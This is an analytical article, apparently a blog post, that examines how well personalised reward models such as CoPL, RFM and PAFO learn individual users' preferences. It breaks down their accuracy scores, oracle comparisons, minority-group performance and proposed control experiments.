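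Each round carries information across one link. After two rounds, a user's vector reflects the other users who labelled the same responses. CoPL uses four rounds, so the vector also reflects users who labelled some of the same responses as those users. Four rounds are just enough to connect the first and third users in the earlier example, who had labelled no pair in common.

CoPL scores a response by multiplying each number in the user's vector by the matching number in the response's vector and adding up the results, which gives the inner product of the two vectors. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry penalty as an ordinary reward model.

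Removing the links to rejected responses lowered the network's accuracy on held-back labels in the two-group test from 84.8% to 72.9%. With only positive links, the network couldn't distinguish a response that the user rejected from one that the user never saw. Removing the matrices and the non-linear function, which some recommender systems do without, lowered accuracy less, to 80.6%.

The graph can only score responses that are already in it, so the second stage trains a language model on the text. Retraining the whole model would take a lot of compute, and labels from users with opposite tastes would push its parameters in opposite directions. CoPL uses adapters, which are small additions to the model's matrices. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 4 million numbers, but an adapter of the size CoPL uses would add the product of two thin matrices with 32,000 numbers in total.

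All users share one adapter, and there are eight others. At each layer of the model, a small network uses the user's vector to select one of the eight and a weight for it between 0 and 1. At a given layer, one user might get the shared adapter plus 0.6 times the second adapter, and another the shared adapter plus 0.9 times the fifth. The user's vector has no other effect on the language model, so if two users have the same adapters and weights at every layer, each response gets the same score for both.

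### Placing a new user in the graph

CoPL adds a new user without further training. It finds the seen users who preferred at least one of the same responses and gives the new user a weighted average of their vectors. The weights depend on how well each seen user's predicted preferences match the new user's labels.

Suppose a new user prefers response a to b and response e to f. For each seen user, CoPL uses the vectors from the graph to calculate the probability that the seen user would have made each choice. It then multiplies these probabilities, raises the product to the power 1/κ, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all seen users in the comparison. The temperature κ controls how strongly CoPL favours the best match. The probabilities in this table come from an illustration by Choi and colleagues.

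| Seen user | Chance of choosing a | Chance of choosing e | Product | Weight if κ = 1 | Weight if κ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The illustration's weights of roughly 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to a temperature of 1. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues set the temperature to 0.07, which raises each product to about the 14th power. At this temperature, user 1 gets nearly seven times the weight of user 2 despite matching the new labels only slightly better. The new user's vector is therefore close to the vector of the best-matching seen user, or to an average of several seen users' vectors if they match about equally well.

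The weighting matters because a plain average would count all neighbours equally, and many of them have a different taste from the new user. In the two-group test, a new user with eight labels would have about 18 neighbours, meaning seen users who preferred at least one of the same responses. About 12 would belong to the new user's group, and the other six would come from the other group but have made the same choice on a pair where the two groups agree.

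Choi and colleagues compared three ways to set a new user's vector in the four-group test, where new users give 16 labels. CoPL's weighted average of seen users' vectors reached 61.6% accuracy, a plain average reached 59.9%, and a new vector trained on the user's labels reached 59.2%. The variable-count results were similar. The trained vector probably did worst because 16 labels can't determine its 512 numbers. Many vectors would fit those labels, including some unlike any used to train the adapters, while a weighted average stays among the vectors of seen users.

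The drawback of this protection is that CoPL assumes somebody in the graph already has roughly the new user's taste, which is always true when the population consists of two or four groups. A new PersonalLLM user with an unusual mixture would get the vector of the nearest match, however distant.

### Which parts of CoPL matter

Choi and colleagues removed parts of CoPL to see how much each contributed. All the results in the table are for seen users in the fixed-count setting, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the base model.

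| | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoPL | 63.81 | 62.57 |
| User vector as an extra word instead of selecting adapters | 62.69 | 62.28 |
| Ordinary learned vectors instead of graph vectors | 62.09 | 56.75 |
| Uniform model | 61.82 | 56.15 |

Without the graph vectors, accuracy in the four-group test falls by 5.8 points, to just above the uniform model's. This version still selects adapters for each user, but it has to learn the user vectors and the language model together, as I2E does. Removing adapter selection lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points in the four-group test and 1.1 in the two-group test. Accuracy therefore depends much more on how a model obtains the user vector than on how the vector enters the language model.

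The comparison doesn't separate two effects of replacing the graph vectors. The replacement vectors get no information from neighbours, and they no longer have their own training stage. Choi and colleagues could have separated these effects by first training user and response vectors on the labels by inner product alone, without message passing, and then training the language model. Recommender systems have used this method for decades, and PReF's starting values come from a similar calculation. If it worked nearly as well as CoPL, most of CoPL's advantage would come from learning the vectors separately from the text.

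The graph could also supply extra training data, since it predicts how every user would label every pair in the pool. Choi and colleagues trained a language model on all these predictions, and it scored 62.8% with two groups and 62.3% with four, slightly worse than CoPL. They attribute this to errors in the predicted labels. They also trained separate reward models for ten users from each group on that user's predicted labels alone, and accuracy fell to 58.1% and 55.3%.

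CoPL's first stage is much more accurate than its second. In the two-group test, the graph predicts about 85% of held-back labels, while the language model predicts 64% of choices between new responses. If 48% of the held-back labels concern agreed pairs and the graph predicts all of those correctly, it must also predict about 71% of the contested ones correctly. The language model predicts only 57% of contested pairs correctly, even though it uses the same user vectors. A model given every user's true group did hardly better, at 58%. By the second stage, CoPL has mostly identified the kind of user, and its remaining errors come largely from failing to recognise in the text what that user would prefer.

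## How to read the accuracy scores

CoPL's 63.8% accuracy in the two-group test doesn't measure how much the model has learned about individual users. Some of its correct predictions are for pairs on which both groups agree. On the other pairs, it can fail because it infers the wrong group for the user or scores the responses incorrectly. The published results are detailed enough to separate these sources of error, at least roughly.

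### How precise the scores are

Choi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the model gives the higher score to the response the user prefers. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so a model that gives the user's choice a 51% chance gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. Random guessing scores 50%.

The scores for seen users, with 10 test pairs each, measure how well a model predicts further choices by people whose labels were in the training data. The scores for unseen users, with 50 test pairs each, measure how well it predicts the choices of anyone in the population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) calls these intra-user and inter-user generalisation, respectively.

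If every prediction were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p over N predictions would be √(p(1 − p)/N). At 64% accuracy, this gives 0.15 points for the 100,000 predictions about seen users and 0.7 points for the 5,000 about unseen users. The 95% margins are about twice that, ±0.3 and ±1.3 points.

The true sampling errors are larger because the predictions aren't independent. On the summaries, a model that puts an unseen user in the wrong group gets nearly all of that user's 50 predictions wrong, which lowers the score by almost a full point. Different users can also have the same test pairs. Choi and colleagues don't report how many distinct pairs the test set contains, but if there were 5,000, each would appear about 20 times. A uniform model that mispredicted an agreed pair would then be wrong all 20 times, and the sampling error of its two-group score would be about 0.5 points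 rather than 0.15.

The uniform model treats all users alike, so its scores for seen and unseen users can differ only because the test samples differ. In the two-group test with the smaller base model, it scored 61.8% for seen users and 62.8% for unseen ones. CoPL scored 63.8% and 63.9%, and Choi and colleagues take such similar scores as a sign that their method for adding new users works. But CoPL's lead over the uniform model was 2.0 points for seen users and 1.1 for unseen ones. With the larger base model, the lead was about 1.9 points for both, so the smaller lead for unseen users in the first test may well be noise. Comparing leads is still safer than comparing raw scores, because an easy set of test pairs raises both models' scores.

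The spreads reported with the scores don't include this sampling error. With the larger base model, CoPL's variable-count score on PersonalLLM had a spread of only 0.01 points over three training runs. If each run had used a fresh test sample, the spread would have been around 0.14. So the runs probably used the same test pairs, in which case the spread measures only the effect of randomness in training. The instructions for Choi and colleagues' code also suggest this, since following them generates the summary and PersonalLLM data from a single random seed.

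### A two-point gain with two parts

Choi and colleagues were surprised that even the uniform model did well in the two-group test, so they scored agreed and contested pairs separately. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for seen users in the fixed-count setting, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

| | Agreed pairs | Contested pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 74.52 | 49.86 | 61.82 |
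| I2E | 73.94 | 49.61 | 61.48 |
| VPL | 72.73 | 50.26 | 61.11 |
| PAL | 70.82 | 49.79 | 59.95 |
| CoPL | 71.23 | 56.89 | 63.81 |
| Group oracle | 71.86 | 57.68 | 64.53 |

The earlier estimate that about 48% of the pairs are agreed comes from solving this equation for the uniform model's total, where s is the share of agreed pairs:

74.52 × s + 49.86 × (1 − s) = 61.82

The rows for CoPL and the group oracle give the same answer.

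*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* describes a game that shows how much knowing the user could help. A player chooses between two responses, either before or after learning who the user is, and wins if the user agrees. In the two-group test, a perfect player always wins after learning who the user is and wins 74% of the time before, by getting every pair the groups agree on and half of those they disagree on. Knowing the user can therefore raise accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, compared with CoPL's lead of 2 points over the uniform model.

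CoPL's overall lead of 2 percentage points combines a gain on contested pairs with a smaller loss on agreed pairs. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 517 concern contested pairs, and CoPL gets 294 of these right compared with 258 for the uniform model, a gain of 7 points. The other 483 concern agreed pairs, where CoPL gets 344 right compared with 360, a loss of 3 points.

The group oracle has a similar loss on agreed pairs, so the cause probably isn't specific to CoPL. In the uniform model's training, the two groups' opposite labels on contested pairs largely cancel out, so the model learns the qualities both groups like, which are the ones that decide agreed pairs. A model for honesty users also learns cues that go with honesty alone, and these interfere when it scores agreed pairs.

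CoPL's training runs show the same trade-off. Across runs, its accuracy had a spread of about 1.6 points on contested pairs and on agreed pairs, but only 0.15 points overall. If the two accuracies had varied independently, the overall spread would have been about 1.1 points. So the runs that did better on contested pairs must have done worse on agreed ones by almost the same amount.

How much personalisation helps therefore depends on the mix of pairs. If CoPL's accuracy on each type stayed the same, its overall lead would disappear once contested pairs made up less than 32% of the test. If one pair in sixteen were contested, roughly the share in UltraFeedback before filtering, CoPL would score 2.6 points below the uniform model. A developer could still prefer CoPL because the uniform model's errors on contested pairs might fall mostly on the same people, which the overall score wouldn't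 show.

### What the group oracle can tell us

The group oracle scores each user's test pairs with the separate reward model that Choi and colleagues trained for the user's true group. It is meant to show how well a reward model could do if it were given each user's group.

On contested pairs, the oracle beats the uniform model by 7.8 points and CoPL beats it by 7.0, so CoPL recovers about 90% of the oracle's advantage. CoPL is still right about only 57 contested pairs in 100, 7 more than a coin toss, so the 90% does not mean its personalisation is near-perfect. The 90% is also uncertain, because the spread between runs is 1.6 points, a fifth of the oracle's advantage.

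CoPL falls further behind the oracle with the 7-billion-parameter base model. The oracle's overall score rises from 64.5% to 66.8%, while CoPL's rises only from 63.8% to 63.9%. CoPL's lead over the uniform model drops from 73% of the oracle's lead to 40%. Choi and colleagues say that CoPL performs comparably to the oracle on contested pairs, but they published the breakdown only for the smaller base model. The larger oracle seems to have learned something about the responses that CoPL didn't.

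A model can score higher than this kind of oracle, which has perfect information about the users but may be poor at judging the text. In the four-group test, CoPL scored 62.6% to the oracle's 61.5% with the smaller base model, and 62.9% to 62.2% with the larger one. The first version of the paper described these results as comparable. In the published version, Choi and colleagues say that CoPL surpasses the oracle, and they attribute this to multi-task learning, in which learning several related tasks together makes a model better at each.

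That is plausible for the four groups because GPT-4's ratings overlap. A response that follows the instructions is often also helpful, so the model can learn something about one group from another group's labels. But the benefit isn't general. The next table compares the oracle with CoPL in the variable-count setting, where the four groups are equally large.

| Preference group | CoPL | Group oracle |
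|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Instruction following | 61.6 | 61.0 |
| Honesty | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| Truthfulness | 57.2 | 58.7 |

Nearly all of CoPL's advantage comes from the helpfulness group. For honesty and truthfulness, separate models did slightly better.

### The trouble with the summaries

Multi-task learning is a much weaker explanation for the results on the Reddit summaries. The rule there is only length, so a program that counted words would predict almost every choice. With the smaller base model, CoPL scored 96.6%, the group oracle 73.1%, and the other five models between 49.5% and 50.1%. With the larger base model, CoPL scored 97.9% and the oracle 77.2%.

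The uniform model can't beat 50% here. I2E, PAL and VPL may have done no better because they learn the user vectors together with the effect of those vectors on the score. Until the vectors separate the two groups, the groups' opposite labels cancel out, so the model doesn't learn to respond to length. Without that response, separating the groups doesn't improve its predictions. CoPL avoids this problem by learning its user vectors first.

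None of this applies to the oracle, because each of its two models is trained on labels from only one group, so the labels don't cancel out. The short-summary model has a consistent label for each of the 19,824 pairs in the pool. Labels from the other group would add no information, because they are the same labels reversed. The small size of the language model, which Choi and colleagues blame for the oracle's low scores, can't be the reason either, because length is an obvious feature and CoPL learned it with the same base model.

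Sharing one model between the groups could still help indirectly. Anything the two groups seem to have in common cancels out, which might make the model rely mainly on length. But a 23-point gain from this would be surprising. Poor training of the oracle seems a more likely explanation.

One possibility is that the oracle's training stopped too early. An example command in Choi and colleagues' code trains CoPL for 1,500 steps with 64 labels per step, a little more than one pass through the 80,000 labels of the two-group test. If they trained the oracle for the same number of passes, each of its summary models would have trained for only about 370 steps. They don't report how long they trained it, and in November 2025 the code's file list still marked the comparison models as "TODO", so outsiders couldn't check.

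A few extra experiments would help to settle the matter:

- Measure the oracle's accuracy on its own training labels. A score near 100% would mean that it memorised the pairs without learning the rule. A score near 73% would mean that it hadn't finished learning.
- Train CoPL's language model only on users who prefer short summaries. If it still scores about 97% for them, learning across groups isn't the reason for its success.
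- Train one model on both groups and tell it each user's true group. If it reaches 97% while separate models stay at 73% after the same number of steps, the multi-task explanation becomes much stronger.

The papers that introduced I2E and PAL both used the short-or-long rule. Running Choi and colleagues' versions of these models on the earlier papers' data would show whether the failures come from too few labels or from how these versions were set up.

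The scores on UltraFeedback-P look more reliable, at least for the uniform model. Kim and Kim trained their own uniform model with a different family of base models, and their results were within about a point of those from Choi's team. The oracle has no such check. If it was poorly trained there too, its 57.7% accuracy on contested pairs is lower than the text allows, and CoPL recovers less than 90% of a good oracle's advantage.

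### Recognising the user and judging the response

CoPL can get a contested pair wrong in two ways, and a simple formula separates them. Let q be the chance that the model treats a user as a member of the right group, and t the chance that it correctly judges which response that group prefers. With two opposed groups, two mistakes cancel out, so the accuracy on contested pairs is

q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − t)

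The group oracle is always given the correct group, so its 57.7% accuracy can stand in for t. If CoPL scores responses as well as the oracle does, its 56.9% implies that q is about 95%. Raising q to 100% would then add only 0.8 points, so most of the room for improvement is in t.

| Users in the right group | Correct judgements of the text | Accuracy on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
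| 100% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 95% | 70% | 68.0% |
| 95% | 97% | 92.3% |

Perfect knowledge of every user's group would add less than a point. Better judgement of the text could add dozens.

The results on summaries support the idea that CoPL is good at recognising users. Even a model that judged length perfectly would make the wrong prediction for every user it had put in the wrong group, so CoPL's 96.6% accuracy means that it treated at least 96.6% of users as members of the right group. This is some of the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on the comparison models, which are weak.

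The same distinction explains why CoPL's graph scores 85% and 90% in the two-group and four-group tests, while its reward model scores only 64% and 63%. The graph's test pairs come from the pool, so other users have usually labelled them, and the graph can in effect reuse the labels of users with the same taste. No one has labelled the reward model's test pairs, so it has to predict the answer from the text.

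Even a graph that grouped every user correctly couldn't score 100%, because some pairs have no label from the user's group. In the two-group test, each group gives 40,000 labels to 25,993 pairs, an average of 1.5 per pair. If the labels are spread at random, about 21% of pairs have none from the user's own group. The other group's labels help little on those pairs, since the two groups disagree about half the time. Perfect grouping would therefore give an accuracy of about 89%, not far above the 85% that CoPL's graph reached. In the four-group test, each group gives the same number of labels, but three other groups also label the pairs, and their labels together probably help the graph more.

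A high graph score shows that eight labels can be enough to find a user's group, but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a response that nobody has seen. Chatbots write new responses all the time, so the reward model's score is the relevant one for them.

Using a larger base model has improved accuracy only slightly so far. In the four-group test, CoPL scored 62.6% with 2 billion parameters, 62.9% with 7 billion and 63.2% with 27 billion. The 27-billion figure comes from a single run, and Choi and colleagues didn't train an oracle at that size. They suggest that models with more than 30 billion parameters could pick up the subtler differences, but a gain of 0.6 points from a model 13 times as large is not encouraging.

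Random errors in GPT-4's ratings may limit the accuracy a model can reach. Suppose two responses are equally helpful and equally honest. Small errors in the scores will sometimes favour one response on helpfulness and the other on honesty, and the pair then counts as contested although nothing in the text explains the disagreement. Selecting contested pairs therefore also selects rating errors. A researcher could have GPT-4 rate a sample of the contested pairs again and count how often the order of the two responses stays the same. If the order often changed, the highest accuracy any model could reach would be well below 100%.

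### Controls that would make the scores clearer

The simplest control is to predict one user's choices with a model fitted to another user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) learns a separate set of weights for each user to turn a language model's representation of a response into a score. It then predicts each user's held-out choices three times, using the user's own weights, those of a randomly chosen other user, and one set fitted to the whole population. It measures the gain from personalisation as the difference between the first two results.

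The same control would take little compute for CoPL, because it only requires scoring again with the user vectors shuffled. In the two-group test, half of the users would receive a vector from the wrong group, so accuracy should fall to 50% on contested pairs and stay near 71% on agreed pairs. Total accuracy would then be about 60.3%, 3.6 points below CoPL's real score and 1.6 below the uniform model's. The 3.6-point drop would measure how much CoPL depends on having the right user's vector, while its 2-point lead over the uniform model shows whether the whole system is worth using. A paper should report both, since a model can depend heavily on its user vectors and still be less accurate than one without any.

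Assigning each label to a random user before training would test whether CoPL's lead over the uniform model depends on knowledge of the users. The graph would then have no real groups to find, but CoPL would keep its nine adapters and two-stage training, so any remaining lead would come from the model's design.

Kim and Kim's swap test would also work for CoPL's unseen users. On the summaries, reversing all of a new user's labels should move that user to the opposite group and reverse nearly every prediction. In the two-group UltraFeedback test, predictions should change on pairs the two groups disagree about but hardly change on pairs they agree about, because no seen user disagrees with everybody else. If predictions on the agreed pairs also changed, the user vectors would contain information other than group membership.

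A separate score for how well a method recognises users would not depend on the reward model. Choi and colleagues publish two-dimensional plots in which users from the same group form visible clusters, but such plots can exaggerate or hide the separation between groups. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* instead runs a synthetic test, where each user's true weights are known, and counts how many users' learned weights are closer to their own true weights than to anyone else's. For CoPL's two and four groups, the equivalent would be the share of users whose nearest neighbours in the graph belong to the same group.

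PersonalLLM has no group oracle, because its users don't fall into groups. CoPL's 74.9% there is 12 points above the uniform model, but we don't know how much higher a model could score. The researchers know each user's four weights, so they could train a reward model that receives those weights in place of a learned user vector. A score of 76% for that model would suggest that CoPL had recovered nearly everything that matters about its users, while 90% would suggest that CoPL was still missing most of the differences between them.

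Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is, and a chatbot trained on the model's scores responds to their size as well as their order. When Kim and Kim replaced VPL's user vectors with noise, they used log-probabilities, which can reveal changes too small to reverse a prediction. The average training penalty on test pairs could reveal such changes in CoPL. A model that is right on 57% of contested pairs and always 57% sure has an average penalty of 0.68, slightly better than the 0.69 for guessing. If it is always 90% sure, its accuracy is the same but its penalty is 1.05, much worse than guessing.

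## Whether a model has learned individuals or a few types

The 10,000 users in the group-based tests have only two or four distinct preferences, so a model could learn everything about them by sorting them correctly and learning one scoring rule per group. CoPL seems to put about 95% of users in the right group in the two-group test, which is close to that limit.

### How much there is to learn about a user

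Identifying which of four equal-sized groups a user belongs to takes 2 bits of information. Two ideal labels could provide this, and each user in the four-group test gives 16 labels.

Estimating a person's own weights takes much more information. Suppose a user's taste is a mixture of four reward models, and we want each weight to the nearest tenth. There are 286 possible sets of weights, so identifying the right one takes about 8.2 bits if all are equally likely. With ten reward models there are 92,378 sets, which takes 16.5 bits. Sixteen binary labels supply at most 16 bits, and randomly chosen labels supply much less because they partly repeat each other.

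### Is every PersonalLLM user different?

Choi and colleagues state that all their PersonalLLM users have different preferences. The users' weights do differ, since two random draws almost never match exactly. But two users with 97% and 98% of their weight on the same reward model will hardly ever choose differently.

A simple measure of how mixed a user's taste is comes from squaring the weights and adding up the results. The sum is 1 if a single reward model decides everything, and 0.25 if four models have equal weight. For K weights from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration a, each squared weight averages a(a + 1) / (Ka(Ka + 1)), so the expected sum is

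(a + 1) / (Ka + 1)

| Population | K | a | Expected sum | Sum if all weights were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues, main experiments | 10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Choi and colleagues | 4 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

In CoPL's population, about 97% of users have more than half of their weight on one reward model, and 53% have more than 90%. In the population that Zhao's team built, about 96% of users have more than 99% of their weight on one model, so those users effectively fall into ten types.

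CoPL's users are more varied than that, but four types would still describe them well. As a rough check, suppose the four reward models' score gaps are independent and have the same spread. A user's choice then matches that of the reward model they weight most on about 92% of the pairs that remain after filtering. A model that learned only which reward model each user weights most, and predicted that reward model's choices perfectly, would therefore score about 92%, while CoPL scored 75%.

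Real reward models are unlikely to be independent, so the 92% is only approximate. But under the same assumptions, a perfect uniform model would score about 65%, close to the actual uniform model's 62.9%. CoPL's 12-point lead over the uniform model is therefore well within what sorting users into types could achieve by itself. CoPL may have learned more than the types, but we can't tell from its accuracy.

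### What the cluster plots and the adapters show

Choi and colleagues' cluster plots look like evidence of personalisation. They were made with t-SNE, which plots each user's vector in two dimensions so that users with similar vectors tend to appear near each other. In the four-group test, CoPL's users form clusters that match their groups, but the users in I2E, I2E-proxy, VPL and PAL don't.

This is good evidence that CoPL found the groups and that the other models mostly failed to, but it can't show that CoPL learned about individuals, because everyone in a cluster has the same preference. Any spread within a cluster can only reflect accidents such as which pairs a user happened to label. The plots cover the summaries and UltraFeedback-P but not PersonalLLM. If the points in a PersonalLLM plot were coloured by each user's weight on one reward model, a gradual change of colour within a cluster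 would suggest that the vectors contain more than the user's type.

Clear clusters don't guarantee good predictions. When Choi's team made one group much larger than the other, the graph that produces the vectors still separated the two groups well, but on UltraFeedback-P the language model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately.

At two layers that the team examined in the four-group test, CoPL also tended to give users in the same group the same adapter, and it left some of the eight adapters unused. Accuracy was much the same whether CoPL had 2, 4, 8 or 16 adapters to choose from. This makes sense if the model needs to handle only a few types. With two adapters at each layer, one layer can separate two groups from the other two, and another layer can split each pair, which is enough to tell four groups apart.

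CoPL could in principle treat members of a group differently, because each user gets a weight on the selected adapter. The published plot shows each user's adapter but not the weight. In the group tests, there would be no reason for the weights to differ within a group anyway.

### When one group is small

CoPL's accuracy for a user depends on how many other users share that user's taste, which wouldn't be the case if it learned each person's taste from that person's labels alone. Choi and colleagues varied the sizes of the four groups while keeping 10,000 users in total and an average of 16 labels per user. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each group.

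| Relative group sizes, in column order | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 71.6 | 57.5 | 61.6 | 57.2 |
| 4 : 3 : 2 : 1 | 71.3 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 52.6 |
| Group oracle | 68.0 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 58.7 |

When truthfulness users go from a quarter of the population to a tenth, their accuracy falls from 57.2% to 52.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so they lose nearly two-thirds of their gain over chance. Accuracy for helpfulness users falls from 71.6% to 64.2%, from above the group oracle to below it. Increasing a group's share has a much smaller effect. At 40% of the population, truthfulness users gain 1.2 points over the balanced test and helpfulness users gain nothing.

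Each truthfulness user still gives 16 labels on average, so CoPL has about as much direct evidence of that user's taste as before. But the number of labels from like-minded users drops from about 40,000 to 16,000, while the number from the other groups rises from 120,000 to 144,000. The clusters stay separate here too, so CoPL probably still separates truthfulness users from the others but learns less about what they like.

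An overall accuracy score would hide the problem. CoPL's average accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 61.9% when the groups are equal and 62.9% when truthfulness users are a tenth of the population. The average rises by one percentage point even though accuracy for one group falls by almost five, because more users have the preference that is easiest to predict.

Group size matters much less on the summaries, where accuracy for both groups stayed stable even at a 1:9 ratio. The two groups' rules are exact opposites there, so learning what one group likes also reveals what the other dislikes. Choi's team argues that on UltraFeedback-P, pairs the groups agree on dilute the smaller group's distinct signal. They suggest giving badly predicted examples more weight in training, but didn't test this.

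A tenth of the population is still 1,000 people with identical preferences. If CoPL already performs poorly for a group that size, I would not expect it to do well for someone whose taste nobody shares, unless that taste is a new combination of qualities the model has already learned.

### The worst-served users

Zhao and colleagues calculated a support rate for each of their 100 mixture users, the average share of the other 99 users who would make the same choices. They treated the 15 users with the lowest support rates as the minority. Every user had 20 labels for training and 20 for testing.

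The slope in the table comes from fitting a straight line to users' accuracy and support rates. A slope of 0.77 means that users whose support rate is 10 points lower have, on average, accuracy 7.7 points lower.

| | Accuracy, 15 least-supported users | Accuracy, other 85 users | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 0.77 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 0.74 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 0.80 |
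| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 0.52 |
| Uniform weights replaced by extra weight on the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 0.47 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 0.42 |

GPO infers a user's taste from examples of earlier choices, and P-RLHF uses a learned user vector, as I2E does. For the least-supported users, VPL and GPO did worse than the model with no information about the user. GPO scored 34% for these users, well below chance, so it must often have predicted the majority's choice for people who wanted the opposite. For everyone else it scored slightly better than the uniform model, and an average over all users would barely show how poorly it did for the least-supported ones.

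PAFO starts with a model trained on all users' labels and trains a copy of it further on the minority's labels. It then trains a single model to reproduce the original model's score gaps for majority users and the copy's score gaps for minority users. The finished model requires the user's identity as input, but not the user's group.

PAFO's 75.0% accuracy for the minority is a large improvement on the uniform model's 57%. The simpler method of giving minority labels more weight reaches 73.3%, and PAFO's lead over it could easily be luck. The 15 minority users have 300 test labels between them, so the lead is only five predictions, 225 correct against 220.

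The minority copy on its own scored 86.7% for the 15 users and 74.5% for the others. So a model can learn these preferences from the available labels, and much of the difficulty is in serving both groups with one set of parameters. The gap was larger in the test with five writing styles, where the minority copy scored 82.7% for users of the three rare styles and 49.4% for everyone else. PAFO scored 74.5% for the rare-style users and 78.7% for the rest.

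These results concern rare types more than individuals, because the two populations consist of five styles and, in effect, ten reward models. PAFO also treats the 15 least-supported users as one group, though they may follow different reward models. Its method needs enough minority users to train a copy on, and a single user would provide only 20 labels.

### More people against more labels from each

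*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, analyses how the number of people and the number of labels from each affect what a model can learn. It considers m people, drawn at random from a population, who each give n labels. The training penalty is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given model, the gap between its average penalty on the training labels and its average penalty across the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

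[g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (W/n + B))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ)

W is how much the penalty varies across one person's labels, on average, and B is how much the average penalty varies from person to person. More labels per person reduce only the error from W. Reducing the error from B takes more people, so even unlimited labels from 100 people would leave some error.

Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 5%. For 80,000 labels, the formula gives these limits:

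| People | Labels from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.042 |

The limit is always lowest with one label per person, and the paper suggests collecting each label from a different person. This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation for the two-group test, where nearly half of users with one label each can't be matched to their group.

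The two results concern different questions. The formula describes how reliably the training labels represent the population, not whether one label is enough to discover a person's taste. To cover new users, the paper gives each person an extra set of labels, not counted in n, from which the model learns that person's weights. This suggests that a developer should collect enough labels from each person to learn their taste, then use the rest of the budget for more people.

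The analysis also covers the case where everyone agrees. In that case, a personalised model can't beat the best uniform one, and it will generally need more data to match it because it has more ways to fit the labels.

### Users with no match in the training data

The same paper tests a reward-feature model, RFM, on users with much more varied tastes than CoPL's groups. RFM has the same basic form as PReF, with learned features in place of PReF's base reward functions. The simulated users care about 13 measurable properties of a text, including its length and its shares of adverbs and vowels. Each user likes or dislikes each property, so there are 8,192 possible users. RFM isn't given these properties and has to learn its features from the labels.

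In the main set-up, each property has a 70% chance of being liked. Sixty users supply the training labels, around 3,200 each, and 500 new users test the model. Only about 5% of the new users would have exactly the same likes and dislikes as someone in the training group. In CoPL's group tests, every new user has hundreds or thousands of exact matches.

| Labels from each new user | RFM's accuracy (%) |
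|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 77.7 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

The paper attributes the weak results at the top of the table to the many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes that fit a few labels. Identifying one of these users takes about 11.5 bits, so five labels aren't enough. If the properties vary independently and by similar amounts, a perfect uniform model would score about 63%, which suggests that a new user with five labels or fewer could be better off without personalisation. CoPL's accuracy levels off at eight labels, while RFM's keeps rising well beyond that, though slowly after 30.

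RFM's accuracy hardly fell when the training labels came from people with more diverse tastes, as long as it had at least 32 features. The features also had to come from training that distinguished between users. A comparison model used a uniform model's internal features and fitted new weights for each user, but with ten labels it did no better than the uniform model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten labels as examples, did no better than chance. Few people would guess from ten choices that someone likes vowels, so this result is not very surprising.

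This is better evidence of individual learning than a test with two or four groups, but it isn't conclusive. Under the same assumptions, the most similar of the 60 training users usually differs from a new user on only one or two of the 13 properties. A method that always found that training user and copied their choices perfectly would be right about three times in four, which is close to RFM's score with 30 labels. I doubt that RFM works this way, because it would make errors both in finding the closest user and in predicting their choices. But the result would be more convincing if the paper reported how well the closest training user's choices predict each new user's.

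Another experiment in the paper leaves one type of user out of training. It uses ten existing reward models as the users of PersonalLLM, trains RFM on the choices of nine, and then gives RFM 50 labels from the tenth. It repeats this, holding out each reward model in turn, and does the same with eight reward models on UltraFeedback. In most cases RFM matched or significantly beat the comparison models. CoPL's tests include no similar experiment. Training CoPL without truthfulness users and then adding some would show whether it can represent a new taste by combining those it has learned, or can only assign people to the nearest existing group.

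### A test for individual learning

A test can detect individual learning only if simulated users of the same type differ from one another. One way to build such users is to give each member of the honesty group a second, weaker preference, perhaps for longer answers or bullet points. A user's score for a response would be its honesty rating plus a small bonus for matching that second preference. The researcher could adjust the size of the bonus until users depart from the group's choice on, say, one pair in five.

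The most informative pairs are those on which a user's choice differs from their group's. A model that assigns every user to the right group and judges the text perfectly, but has learned nothing about individuals, will get all of these pairs wrong. Accuracy over all pairs wouldn't reveal much, because a model that had learned only the groups could still score 80%.

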